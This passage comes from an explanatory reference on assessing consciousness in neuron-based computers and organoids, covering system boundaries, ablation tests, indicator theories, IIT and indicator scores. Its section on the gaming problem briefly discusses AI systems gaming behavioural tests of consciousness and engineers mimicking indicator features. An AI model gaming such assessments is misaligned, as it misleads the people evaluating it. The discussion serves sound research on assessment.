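| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1s choosing moves jointly | about 70% |
| Groups of CL1s with separate parts of the task | about 80% |

In another test, linking seven units raised accuracy at recognising symbols from about 80% to 99%.

These gains don't require the cultures to form a larger mind, or even to affect one another. Suppose that seven separate units each identify one of two symbols correctly 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that a program takes a majority vote. The vote is right with probability

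$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{7-k} \approx 0.967$$

With many symbols to choose from, the wrong votes scatter and the figure can pass 99%. Real units probably make errors on some of the same symbols, which would lower the figure, but voting alone could explain most of the improvement. The company's explanation is similar. Johnson Zhou of Cortical Labs says in WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026), a Dutch news report, that differences between cultures affect the result less when the cultures work together.

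The company also says that the units divided up tasks without being taught to. This claim is more interesting, but the 80% score came from a set-up in which the researchers assigned the parts. Specialisation doesn't show unity either. *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment* (2026) describes small groups of simulated spiking networks that took turns controlling a task. In a group that had to swing up a jointed pendulum, two networks made 46.7% and 47.5% of the decisions and seemed to handle different phases of the swing. A rule for choosing which network's move to use and training on a shared goal were enough to produce this division of labour.

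*Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes a network in which the tissue itself makes the connections. A team led by Yoshiho Ikeuchi at the University of Tokyo placed one, two or three organoids on a chip and waited more than two weeks while the grouped ones grew nerve fibres into each other and their activity became synchronised. The team then stimulated two sites 100 times each, every day for two weeks. In the groups of three, it stimulated two organoids and recorded from the third, whose responses to the two signals became easier to tell apart. Single organoids and pairs showed no such change. A trained program still told the responses apart, but the signals it read had travelled from one organoid to another through living connections.

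Whether HIVE's units are one system or many depends on what passes between them. If each culture responds separately and a program adds up the answers, there are 15 systems. If activity in one culture continually changes activity in the others and comes back to affect the first, the case for a single system is stronger. Even then, the amount and speed of the exchange matter. Two people on the telephone affect each other constantly, but nobody thinks they become one subject. Neurons within a culture exchange signals over milliseconds through huge numbers of connections, whereas the Doom software exchanged a couple of dozen numbers with its culture ten times a second. A similar link between CL1s would carry much less information, and more slowly, than the connections within a culture. Cortical Labs still plans to study how the units pass signals and feedback to one another, so the sensible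 default is to treat HIVE as 15 separate candidates for consciousness.

The theories disagree about how much the software in the middle matters. A functionalist could accept a fast enough software link as equivalent to a nerve fibre. IIT ties consciousness to physical cause and effect, so applying it requires looking at the hardware that carries the signals. Under IIT, two groups of units that run the same program could get different verdicts.

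### The robot dog

It's easy to give a robot dog's neurons too much credit because it looks more like an animal than a grid on a screen does. In *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, Nield (2026) reports that cells on a Cortical Labs chip directed the dog to a target on a simple map. Brett Kagan, the company's chief executive, says robots are already good at physical control but struggle with "higher order control", such as deciding where to go. The neurons were there to help with direction, since ordinary robotics can handle balance and leg movement.

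Nield says the set-up was the same as in the simulated navigation task. If so, the cells received the same sort of pulses in both tasks, and nothing at the electrodes distinguished the real target from the simulated one. An assessor judging the tissue alone should therefore score it about the same in both. The whole system does gain a physical body, but the assessor would have to explain why that body belongs to the neurons and not to the robot's own controller.

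### The same dispute about language models

People who assess digital AI disagree in a similar way about the context window, the text a language model can take into account when it produces the next word. The model's trained weights stay fixed during a conversation. On one view, the context is external, like a notepad, and the model itself runs once per word, from input to output, with no feedback and no memory of the previous run. On the other view, the system includes the text and the repeated runs. Each new word becomes part of the next input, so the system has a feedback loop and something like a working memory.

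A closed loop with neurons raises the same issue, because the software feeds the results of the cells' activity back to them. Assessors should at least be consistent, so anyone who dismisses the context window as a notepad shouldn't credit a culture with remembering the agent's position when only the simulation stores it.

Unlike a language model, which does nothing between runs, a culture stays active without the outer loop. Its neurons fire spontaneously, excite one another and change their connections even when the software is off. The tissue alone is therefore a more natural unit to assess than a language model without its context.

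### A rule for drawing the boundary

The assessor should first define the boundary of the system being assessed in one sentence, such as "the neurons on this chip, without the encoder, the decoder or the game". The assessor should then score each serious candidate separately, and never combine parts of several candidates into one score. For example, it would be a mistake to count a culture as living because of its cells and as able to plan because of its software, as if one thing had both properties. If the claim is about the whole machine, the assessor should also score the same machine with a simulator in place of the cells. If the score barely changes, the assessment is about the software, and the methods for ordinary AI apply.

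Ablation then helps to decide which part deserves credit for an ability. Each test answers a different question:

| Test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Silence the cells or replace their output with noise | Whether the software needs a signal from them |
| Train the readout directly on the pulses | Whether the cells add anything to the encoder's work |
| Freeze the encoder and decoder | Whether performance can improve without changes in the software |
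| Replace the cells with a fixed model of their early responses | Whether later changes in the cells matter |
| Cut the links between units but keep the final vote | Whether the units gain anything by affecting one another |

For Doom, the entry for "learns from reward" would be "yes" for the whole machine, since the encoder is built to learn from reward, and "not shown" for the neurons. For the Braille reader, the entry for "learns to classify letters" would be "yes" for the machine and "no" for the organoids, because the SVM did the learning.

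Ablation shows how much the cells and the software each contribute to performance, which is only part of what an assessor needs to know. A culture that contributed nothing to a game of Doom would still have its cells, connections and spontaneous activity, and on some theories those matter for consciousness.

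## Choosing a framework and adapting it to living cells

After deciding which part of a machine to judge, an assessor needs criteria. No theory of consciousness is generally accepted, so most researchers could reasonably ignore a verdict based on one. The indicator method draws on several theories. Butlin, Long and colleagues set it out in a 2023 report and developed it in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published online in 2025. They built it for digital AI, so parts of it have to change for a machine that is partly alive.

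### From a theory to an indicator

The method starts with neuroscientific theories, which have at least some experimental support, and concentrates on those with implications researchers can check in an AI system. The Debrief's *Conscious AI*, a news report on the method, lists the main ones. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting information to many specialised systems. Recurrent processing theory emphasises feedback between stages of perception. Higher-order theories require a system to represent its own mental states, and attention schema theory requires it to model its own attention. The list also includes predictive processing, agency and embodiment. These theories disagree, so some must be wrong, but a property that matters on a plausible theory should still affect an assessor's credence that a system is conscious.

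In the human brain, the global workspace depends on long-range connections between areas of the cortex. These connections make a little selected information available to many subsystems at once. An indicator based on the global workspace has to describe this function rather than the anatomy, because requiring a cortex would rule out every computer in advance.

A good indicator has to meet four demands:

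- It captures what separates conscious from unconscious processing according to the theory.
- It leaves out anatomical details that the theory doesn't need.
- It refers to something researchers can examine.
- It excludes systems that nobody seriously considers conscious.

These demands conflict, because each detail that an assessor removes lets more systems in. Two terms from medical testing describe the trade-off. If $C$ means that a system is conscious and $I$ that it has the indicator, then

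$$\text{sensitivity} = P(I \mid C), \qquad \text{specificity} = P(\text{not } I \mid \text{not } C)$$

A system is much less likely to be conscious if it lacks a highly sensitive indicator, and much more likely if it has a highly specific one. Nobody can measure an indicator's sensitivity or specificity directly, because that would require a varied set of systems already known to be conscious or not. The assessor has to estimate both from theory.

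The experiments behind these theories also limit what we can conclude from them. A typical experiment compares people who notice a faint image with people who miss it. The two groups share many background conditions, including living neurons, a body and a working brainstem. The experiment can show what makes the difference when these conditions are all in place, but not whether the same factor would be enough without them.

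A digital computer lacks nearly all the biological background conditions, whereas a neuron culture has living neurons but lacks the rest. According to *Human brain slice cultures*, a review of research on brain slices kept alive in the laboratory, many neuroscientists think consciousness requires the brainstem's arousal systems and loops through the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. A slice lacks both, as does a flat layer of cortical and hippocampal cells on a chip. An indicator in a culture is therefore weaker evidence than the same indicator in an animal.

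### Behaviour and the gaming problem

The method gives more weight to a system's internal processes than to its behaviour, mainly because of language models. They learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of experience, so they would produce such descriptions whether or not they had any experiences. The blog post *The New AI Consciousness Paper* adds that companies also train their models to deny being conscious, so neither a model's claim to be conscious nor its denial is believable. This is the gaming problem, in which a system can show a marker of consciousness without having what the marker normally indicates. The blog post *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* discusses Birch's warning that AI systems will have incentives to game behavioural tests.

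Palminteri and Wu (2026) dispute this ranking in *Beyond computational equivalence*. They argue that scientists who study consciousness in humans and animals rely on observable behaviour, and that it should be the key evidence for machines too. That reasonably describes research on animals, whose behaviour nobody designed to persuade us. But behaviour doesn't help much in assessing today's cultures, because theirs consists of a few simple choices, and the surrounding software may be responsible for those.

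Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) generalise the worry in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. A mimic has certain superficial features because they resemble those of something else. One example is a doll that cries when a child tips it over. Crying is good evidence of distress in a baby, but the manufacturer's wish to imitate babies fully explains the doll's crying. A mimic could still be conscious, but showing that would take a separate argument.

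The same worry could apply to internal features. An engineer could use a published list of indicators to add modules that fit the wording of each one without performing the function it describes. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) discusses mimicry. Schwitzgebel co-wrote the paper, so the mimicry argument and the indicator method do not belong to opposing camps. Internal features do seem harder to fake. If global workspace theory is right, a mechanism that actually selects information and broadcasts it is a workspace, whatever the engineer's motive for building it.

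Gaming is much less of a problem for neuron cultures. Nobody trained the cells on human speech, and their output is a pattern of spikes that does not resemble a person's report of an experience. Their synapses resemble those in a brain through common origin rather than mimicry, since they are human synapses.

Software can reintroduce the problem, though. If a company connected a culture to a language model, the resulting speech would be no better evidence of consciousness than any other chatbot's. Selection could also reintroduce it. A laboratory that kept choosing growth methods because they produced brain-like rhythms would eventually get tissue with those rhythms, but perhaps little else that normally accompanies them. A company worried about regulation might select against the same rhythms. Assessors should therefore ask what the maker was optimising for.

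### The functionalist assumption

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Computational functionalism adds that the relevant functions are computations. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out that the 2023 report covered only theories compatible with this assumption, and that the report acknowledged its conclusions depended on it.

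The assumption is more controversial than its popularity in AI research suggests. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical blog post, notes that only about a third of the philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted functionalism. Computational functionalism is a stronger claim, so it can't have more support and may have much less.

In a well-known argument that consciousness doesn't depend on what a brain is made of, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did, so the person's behaviour never changes. It would be strange if consciousness vanished at some particular neuron, or faded away while the person went on describing it, so the silicon brain is presumably conscious too. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question, because if consciousness depends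 on the material, swapping the parts does change something, even if nobody notices.

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that such a replacement is possible. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to AI consciousness, describes her view that the laws of nature don't allow other materials to carry out a brain's functions. One of her examples is nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. This shows how hard the replacement would be, but not that consciousness depends on nitric oxide.

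The thought experiment is useful for assessing cell cultures whether or not it succeeds. Suppose engineers replaced all 200,000 cells on a chip with perfect silicon substitutes. A computational functionalist would have to give both chips the same score, so any entry that would change after the swap doesn't belong among the functional indicators.

*Can we assess consciousness in AI?* makes a related criticism of the indicator method. Computational indicators can never have better empirical support than the biological processes that carry out those computations in human brains, because those processes are what researchers measure. An experiment that links consciousness to broadcasting also links it to the neurons that do the broadcasting. This leaves a large gap between the evidence and digital AI, which has no neurons. The gap is smaller for a neuron culture, but the experiments studied whole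 brains.

### Which living properties matter

Butlin and colleagues derived no indicators from biological substrate views because conventional AI plainly fails to meet the conditions these views impose. That reason doesn't apply to a CL1, which contains living human neurons.

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* states the underlying requirement more narrowly, as the claim that having experiences requires having biological states. On either wording, meeting the condition removes an objection to a system's being conscious but doesn't show that it is conscious.

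The assessment also depends on why life is supposed to be necessary for consciousness. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes a version of biological naturalism on which computers fall short because they can't reach some kind of sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they lack a metabolism. On this version, biology matters only as a means to that sophistication, so being alive doesn't count in favor of a culture that chooses between three moves. It would count only if living processes mattered in themselves.

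In Seth's own theory, feelings are what it is like from the inside for a brain to regulate its body. The brain has to predict and control internal conditions such as heart rate and blood sugar to keep the animal alive. A neuron culture has no heart rate to control. Each cell maintains its own membrane and energy supply, but the machine does everything else needed to keep the culture alive, and nothing the network does in a game affects that.

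Dependence on a machine doesn't by itself rule out consciousness, because a patient on a ventilator can be fully conscious. But the patient's brain still receives signals from a body and helps to regulate it. Engineers could give a culture something similar by building a loop in which the neurons' firing controlled their supply of nutrients. On Seth's theory, such a loop would matter more than how well the culture played Pong, and would be a reason for more caution.

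Seth also discusses properties that a culture has more clearly. One is "mortal" computation, which can't be separated from the hardware that performs it. Whatever a culture has learned dies with its cells, whereas software runs identically on any suitable computer. Seth cites the CL1 among technologies whose function depends more closely on their material. He also describes research suggesting that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of harmful molecules, so part of a culture's activity may serve to maintain its cells.

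Block's view concerns how neurons signal. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, he separates functional roles from the mechanisms that fill them. In humans the two always occur together, so we can't tell which of them consciousness depends on. His "meat hypothesis" is that the mechanism matters as well as the role. A neuron culture has much of the mechanism but hardly any of the roles, unlike a language model, which may have some of the roles without the mechanism.

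Block has an electrochemical mechanism in mind, in which an electrical spike travels along a neuron and triggers the release of chemicals that drift across a gap and affect the next cell. His evidence comes from comb jellies, possibly the first animals to branch off from all the others. During at least one stage of life, their nervous system seems to be almost entirely electrical, and they have not given rise to any strong candidates for consciousness, whereas animals with electrochemical systems have. This is suggestive, but it is a single split in the tree of life, and comb jellies differ from other animals in many ways. Closer To Truth's *Block's Biological Reductionism* quotes Block as offering the mechanism only as "an example of a candidate".

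Critics of Seth raise a more general objection in replies collected in the blog post on his article. Matthias Michel says that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that our bodies keep regulating themselves under anaesthesia. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea ask for a test of whether Seth's proposed properties occur only when consciousness does. As indicators of consciousness, the properties may be sensitive but are not specific.

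For cultures there is a simple way to apply this objection. The DishBrain experiment used kidney cells as a control, and an assessment can do the same on paper:

| Living property | Neuron culture | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism and voltage across cell membranes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | Yes for each cell, but the culture depends on the machine | The same |
| Spikes that trigger chemical signals at synapses | Yes | No |
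| Large-scale waves of ions that coordinate a whole brain | No, although smaller waves are possible | No |
| Regulating a body by predicting its internal state | No | No |

A property that neurons share with kidney cells shouldn't raise anyone's credence that a neuron culture is conscious unless they would also raise it for a dish of kidney cells. Defenders of cellular sentience will accept doing both. Everyone else has to rely mainly on the third row, which is Block's.

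### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) fits neither group. It ties consciousness to a physical system's causal power over itself, meaning how much the system's present state limits what its past could have been and what its future can be. IIT's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of this power is lost when the system is split into parts in the least damaging way. A heap of sand scores about zero because it has no causal power as a whole.

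*From cacophony to hierarchy* gives worked examples from the IIT literature. Of two networks with six on-off units each, the one whose signals mostly run in a single direction has a Φ of 0.48, and the one with dense and varied feedback has a Φ of 11,452. Two systems that behave identically can also have very different Φ values. A network of four units has a Φ of 391.25, while a 117-unit computer that reproduces its output exactly has a Φ of less than 6.

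For a neuron-based computer, this means that the encoder and decoder add little to the score if they run on ordinary processors, however sophisticated their programs are. The tissue could score much higher, since its neurons excite and inhibit one another through physical connections. A culture would not score lower for never having played a game, because learning would matter only through its effects on the cells.

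Nobody can calculate Φ for a real culture, partly because there are too many ways to divide its cells into two groups. Four units can be divided in 7 ways, but 200,000 cells can be divided in $2^{199{,}999} - 1$ ways, a number with about 60,000 digits. The calculation also requires knowing how each cell affects the others, which 60 electrodes can't reveal. Researchers instead use simpler measurements inspired by IIT. According to the review of brain slices, a slice's Φ is probably very low compared with an intact brain's, because slices lack long-range connections. But under IIT, a low Φ can still mean a little consciousness.

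The theory is also controversial, partly because of results like the six-unit network. Few people would expect six switches to have any experience.

### When almost anything qualifies

Those six switches are an extreme case of the minimal implementation problem, which is that very simple systems can satisfy an indicator if its wording is loose enough. For example, two neurons that excite each other form a feedback loop, and a thermostat responds to the results of its own actions. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller's argument that, on a loose enough version of functionalism, even a bucket of water might briefly share the organisation of a brain if we divided the water into the right parts. The bucket would then count as having a mind, which goes further than using its ripples to tell "zero" from "one". Shiller's remedy is to restrict what can count as a part, for example by requiring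 that parts play their roles because of their own causal powers.

Loosely worded indicators of consciousness are a bigger problem for neuron cultures than for digital AI. An engineer has to decide to put feedback into a program, and anyone with the code can see what it does, but neurons grow feedback connections by themselves. They also fire spontaneously and adapt to repeated stimulation, so almost any healthy, mature culture will satisfy such an indicator.

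Suppose 99% of conscious systems have feedback connections, but so do 95% of unconscious networks of living neurons. Finding feedback in a culture would then multiply the odds that it is conscious by only $0.99/0.95 \approx 1.04$. Finding none would multiply them by $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. These figures are invented, but they show how failing a loosely worded indicator can be strong evidence that a culture is not conscious, while meeting it provides very little evidence that it is.

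An assessor can reduce the problem by writing down the simplest system that would pass each indicator. If two neurons in a dish would pass, the wording needs to be stricter. The revised indicator can cover how much of the property the culture has and whether the property affects how the culture functions, as when feedback changes how the network handles the next input. The opposite mistake is to keep adding requirements until only an adult human passes. Such an indicator would give very few false positives, but it would miss conscious animals and simple conscious cultures, if any exist.

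### Keeping three lists

A framework for living machines therefore needs a list of functional indicators, a list of living properties, and a separate entry for IIT. Some researchers already combine approaches in this way. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes biological similarity among its features, alongside recurrence and integration. *From cacophony to hierarchy* arranges theories by the level of description they treat as critical, from behaviour to the organism and its environment. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) suggests that biological naturalism could help identify which kinds of information processing matter. If it did, some entries might eventually move from the biological list to the functional one.

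It would be easy to add the three results together, but the total would make no sense on any of the theories:

| View | What a conscious culture would need | What being alive contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The right computations | Nothing by itself |
| Biological naturalism (Seth) | The right living properties, and possibly much more | It meets a necessary condition |
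| Meat hypothesis (Block) | The right functional roles and the right mechanism | It can supply the mechanism |
| Cellular sentience | Living cells | Everything |
| IIT | A physical structure with enough influence on itself | Nothing by itself, though neurons tend to form such structures |

A functionalist would object to raising a system's score because it is alive. Seth and Block would also object, because on their views a living mechanism is one requirement among others, and meeting it doesn't make up for missing the rest. Each list therefore needs its own result, which an assessor can then weigh by how plausible the theories behind it are.

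## Scoring the functional indicators one by one

Butlin and colleagues list fourteen functional indicators. Three systems are useful to compare because their cells had very different roles: the CL1 culture that steered a simulated agent towards food, the mouse organoid that balanced a pole after closed-loop training, and an organoid used as a fixed reservoir, as in the Braille reader and Brainoware. Each score covers only the living tissue, not the encoder, the decoder, the task or any training program.

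The scores below are this reference's own, except where the text credits someone else. They use four labels:

- Present: an experiment has shown the property in the tissue.
- Partial: the evidence supports part of the definition, or only a weak reading of it.
- Unknown: there is a specific reason to suspect the property, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter.
- Absent: nothing about the tissue, the task or the results suggests the property.

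"Absent" applies to the system as it ran. The same cells might earn a different score with richer input or a harder task.

| Indicator | What it requires | CL1 culture | Pole organoid | Reservoir organoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT-1 | Algorithmic recurrence in the processing of input | Partial | Unknown | Partial |
| RPT-2 | Organised, integrated representations of what the system perceives | Absent | Absent | Unknown |
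| GWT-1 | Specialised systems (modules) that can work in parallel | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| GWT-2 | A workspace with limited capacity and a way of selecting what enters it | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| GWT-3 | Broadcast of the workspace's contents to all modules | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| GWT-4 | Attention that depends on the system's state and can consult modules in turn | Absent | Absent | Absent |
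| HOT-1 | Perception that is generative, top-down or noisy | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| HOT-2 | Monitoring that tells reliable perceptions from noise | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| HOT-3 | Beliefs that guide action and follow the results of that monitoring | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| HOT-4 | Sparse, smooth coding that forms a space of qualities | Unknown | Unknown | Partial |
| AST-1 | A predictive model of the system's own attention, used to control it | Absent | Absent | Absent |
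| PP-1 | Predictive coding in the processing of input | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AE-1 | Learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially with flexible responses to competing goals | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| AE-2 | A model of how outputs change inputs, used in perception or control | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |

Turning the columns into percentages would be a mistake because nobody can calibrate such numbers, as Koch (2026) explains in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*. Calibration would mean checking that about 70% of the systems given a 70% probability of being conscious turn out to be conscious. Koch also argues that applying an indicator outside biology requires a "bridge assumption" about what carries over from brains, and he suggests comparing systems by their physical mechanism, causal organisation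 and dynamics. A neuron culture is close to a brain in mechanism but very far from one in organisation, so the assumption it needs is mostly about wiring.

### Recurrent processing

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory to explain vision. On this theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas and extract features, which can happen unconsciously. Experience arises when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the exchange builds an organised scene. Some of the evidence comes from backward masking, in which people don't notice an image because a second one quickly follows it, even though the first has already set off a forward sweep.

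RPT-1 requires algorithmic recurrence, which means that a system applies the same operation repeatedly to its own results. If $u$ is the input and $h_k$ is the system's state after $k$ rounds, then

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, u)$$

Physical feedback is a loop of connections that carries a neuron's output back to affect that neuron. Software can have algorithmic recurrence without such a loop, by passing data through a stack of identical layers. Butlin and colleagues chose algorithmic recurrence for their indicator because a physical requirement would have had little relevance to ordinary AI.

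Neuron cultures contain physical loops, but a loop counts towards RPT-1 only if it helps to process the input. Some loops may carry only the spontaneous bursts that occur with or without stimulation. Others may return a signal that adds nothing to the network's first response.

A lasting effect of the input isn't enough either. A synapse that has just been very active runs short of transmitter and responds more weakly for a while, so the next pulse reaches a changed network even if no signal has travelled around a loop.

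The CL1 culture receives the three directions of the smell as pulses that differ only in frequency, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the cells have to turn this into a spatial difference. The individual pulses are identical, so if the culture responds differently to the three signals, earlier pulses must be changing its response to later ones. That would show that the network has an internal state, but synaptic fatigue could explain that state as well as loops in the network could.

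Brainoware also scores "partial" because its prediction of a chaotic series relied on a similar trace of earlier inputs. The evidence for the pole organoid is weaker because a direct connection between its input and output neurons might be enough for the task. The team chose those neurons after checking which neurons responded to which.

The way to settle whether a system meets RPT-1 is to cut its feedback loop and see what it loses. Sanyal (2026), in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, did this with a software agent whose feedback loop kept a response going after a brief stimulus. Removing the feedback and the component that accumulated it reduced the lingering response by 27.9%, while the same operation made no difference to a version of the agent without the loop. Sanyal cautions that the agent is not a neural model of Lamme's theory and that the test worlds are toys, but the same approach would work in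 tissue.

For example, an experimenter could grow neurons in two chambers joined by microscopic channels and give some of the cells a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash silences them. The flash should come just after the first wave of activity has passed from chamber one to chamber two, because an earlier flash would also interrupt that wave. Suppose that two inputs normally become easier to tell apart from the activity in chamber one over the next tenth of a second, and that the flash prevents this. The returning signals would then be doing some of the processing, and RPT-1 would move to "present".

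RPT-2 concerns the representation that recurrence produces, in which objects stand out from a background and have positions relative to one another. The culture received one number and the pole organoid received an angle, so neither had a scene to organise. The Braille organoids received a pattern spread over eight electrodes, so it at least makes sense to ask whether they organised it. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* leaves the question of how the tissue transforms such patterns to future work. One test would be to train the readout on letters at one position on a larger array, then shift the letters to neighbouring electrodes. If the old readout still worked, the tissue would be representing something like a shape, not just a list of stimulated sites.

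Lamme's theory also has a biological reading, which Butlin and colleagues set aside. On that reading, recurrence matters because it recruits particular transmitters and receptors that help synapses change. Living neurons could satisfy this condition, so it belongs on the list of living properties. But the theory may apply only to vision, in which case it would imply very little about tissue in a dish.

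### Global workspace

According to global workspace theory, the contents of specialised modules compete for a place in a limited-capacity workspace, which broadcasts the winner. In the brain, entry to the workspace is an abrupt, all-or-nothing event called ignition.

The navigating culture's three recording regions affect the agent differently, but this is weak evidence that they are modules, because the experimenters drew the borders and nothing suggests that the cells on either side do different kinds of work. A double dissociation would be better evidence for GWT-1. In a double dissociation, silencing one group of cells damages one ability and spares another, and silencing a second group does the reverse.

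Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, explain why modules are hard to find in isolated tissue. Neurologists recognise Broca's area by its connection with speech. An organoid does not speak, see or hear, so researchers have no ability to link to any of its parts. Owen and colleagues also ask what information could enter a workspace in tissue without sense organs. Neuron-based computers partly avoid both problems, because the encoder supplies an input and the decoder gives the output a use. An experimenter could train one culture on two tasks and look for cells that matter to only one of them.

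Montoya and Montoya (2023) are more generous about DishBrain's parts in *What Is It Like to Be A Brain Organoid?*, the earliest theory-by-theory assessment of the system. They credit the culture with a simple motor system and arguably a minimal attentional system, since it seemed to track the ball. They still conclude that workspace theory does not fit, because they find no value system or long-term memory. The attentional system is doubtful too, because GWT-2 requires selection among competing signals, and during a rally the electrodes signalled only the ball's position.

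Activity that spreads through a whole culture is not a broadcast in the workspace sense unless it carries selected information. Bursts often spread this widely, so broadcast is the workspace property that a culture could most easily seem to have. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, activity was concentrated near the stimulating electrodes in the first episode and had spread across the decoding regions by the fifth.

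A better test would send two conflicting signals to different sites at once and gradually change their relative strength. If the culture had a workspace, one signal should abruptly become dominant, and recordings from every region should contain information about that signal and almost none about the other. A gradual blend would count against a workspace. If the culture passed, the next test would be whether separate groups of cells used the dominant signal for different purposes, which GWT-3 requires. Testing GWT-4 would require a task with several stages, in which the result of one stage determined which module the system consulted next. None of the three systems has been given a task like that.

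More elaborate tissue could change these scores. Scientists can already join organoids that resemble different brain regions into an "assembloid". Owen and colleagues ask proponents of workspace theory how many specialised systems a global broadcast needs, and whether one or two would be enough. They also note that a system of only a few units might implement a workspace. If so, the theory has its own version of the minimal implementation problem.

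### Higher-order theories

HOT-1 to HOT-3 come mainly from perceptual reality monitoring, a higher-order theory in which the brain represents its own states by continually checking whether activity in its sensory areas reflects something real or is only noise.

HOT-1 is an odd fit for living cells because it accepts "noisy" perception, and neurons are always noisy. Neurons on a chip fire spontaneously and respond differently to identical pulses, so every living culture would satisfy the indicator if it were read literally. In the theory, though, noise matters because it creates a need for monitoring. All three systems therefore score "partial", since they have the noise but show no sign of the rest of what the theory describes. The score would rise if researchers found generative activity, such as a pattern that normally follows one particular input and later reappears without it, more often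 than by chance and more often than before training.

HOT-2 requires the tissue itself to monitor how reliable its responses are. A program can sometimes estimate this from the spikes, but then the program is doing the monitoring. Research on animals suggests that a better test would be to let the tissue decline difficult choices. Activity in a fourth region of the chip could mean "skip this move" and earn a small but certain score.

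A culture might learn to skip whenever the signal was weak, without monitoring its own processing. The test must therefore compare trials with identical signals, some that force the culture to move and others that let it skip. If the culture skips mainly when it would have made a mistake, it should be more accurate on the moves it chooses to make than on forced moves. This would suggest that the network responds to the quality of its own processing, although a lapse in general activity could produce a similar pattern and would need a separate check.

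HOT-3 adds a general belief system that guides action and a tendency to accept what the monitoring marks as reliable. There is no evidence of either in any of the three systems.

HOT-4 concerns the character of experience. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and a system could capture such relations if similar inputs produced similar patterns of activity, which is what "smooth" means in the definition. "Sparse" means that only a small share of the neurons respond to any one input. The Braille readout recognised letters that the sensor had touched at five different depths, so the organoids' responses must have kept some similarity between different presses of the same letter. The encoder may have created that similarity, but the tissue preserved it, which is enough for a score of "partial".

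An experimenter could easily test the navigating culture by adding pulse frequencies between the usual three and checking whether the responses also fall in between. For the pole organoid, the experimenter could use angles between those it has already encountered. Testing for sparseness would require an electrode array dense enough to distinguish individual neurons.

### Attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who developed attention schema theory, argues that we think we have subjective awareness because the brain models its own attention. AST-1 requires a model that predicts the state of attention and helps control it.

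A system must have attention before it can model its own attention. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, a 2008 paper on cultures that controlled simulated animals, lists the absence of attention and behavioural drives as an advantage of working with cultures, because it makes the network simpler to study. The paper assumes this absence rather than measuring it, but no later experiment with the three systems gives a reason to reject the assumption. Researchers could begin testing for attention by giving a culture two independent signals, only one of which mattered at a time, and a cue indicating which one. If the relevant signal came to have a stronger effect, the culture would have a basic form of attention. Meeting AST-1 would also require evidence that some activity in the network predicted shifts of attention before they occurred, and that disrupting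 this activity made attention harder to control.

### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a broad view of the brain as a machine for anticipating its inputs. PP-1 requires a particular mechanism, predictive coding, in which one part of the system predicts the activity of another and the difference between prediction and input corrects the estimate. If $\mu$ is the current estimate of what is causing the input $o$, and $g(\mu)$ is the input it predicts, then in a simple version

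$$\varepsilon = o - g(\mu), \qquad \Delta\mu = \eta\, g'(\mu)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the prediction error, $g'(\mu)$ measures how strongly the prediction depends on the estimate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The system needs something that carries the prediction, something that carries the error, and a connection through which the error changes the estimate.

DishBrain's improved play doesn't show that its cells used predictive coding. The cells may have improved without reducing free energy, or reduced it in some other way. DishBrain still looks like a candidate because its feedback came from the free energy principle, and predictive coding is one way to reduce free energy. *Neuroengineering Frontiers*, a review of neural interfaces, describes the DishBrain loop as in line with predictive-coding principles. The same argument, with the same uncertainties, could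 extend to the CL1 culture, whose feedback has the same design.

A very simple rule shows why. Suppose a culture's connections can be in a good arrangement, which usually hits the ball, or a bad one, which usually misses. Random pulses after a miss tend to scramble the connections, so the culture leaves a bad arrangement with probability $b$ in each round. Orderly pulses after a hit leave the connections mostly alone, so it leaves a good arrangement with a smaller probability $a$. In the long run, the share of time it spends in a good arrangement is

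$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

With invented values of $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.05$, the share is 80%. A culture that started at 50% would improve a lot, and its input would become more predictable. An observer could truthfully describe it as moving towards states with less surprise. But the culture simply changes less when its input is predictable, and nothing in it represents the ball, predicts the next pulse or computes an error.

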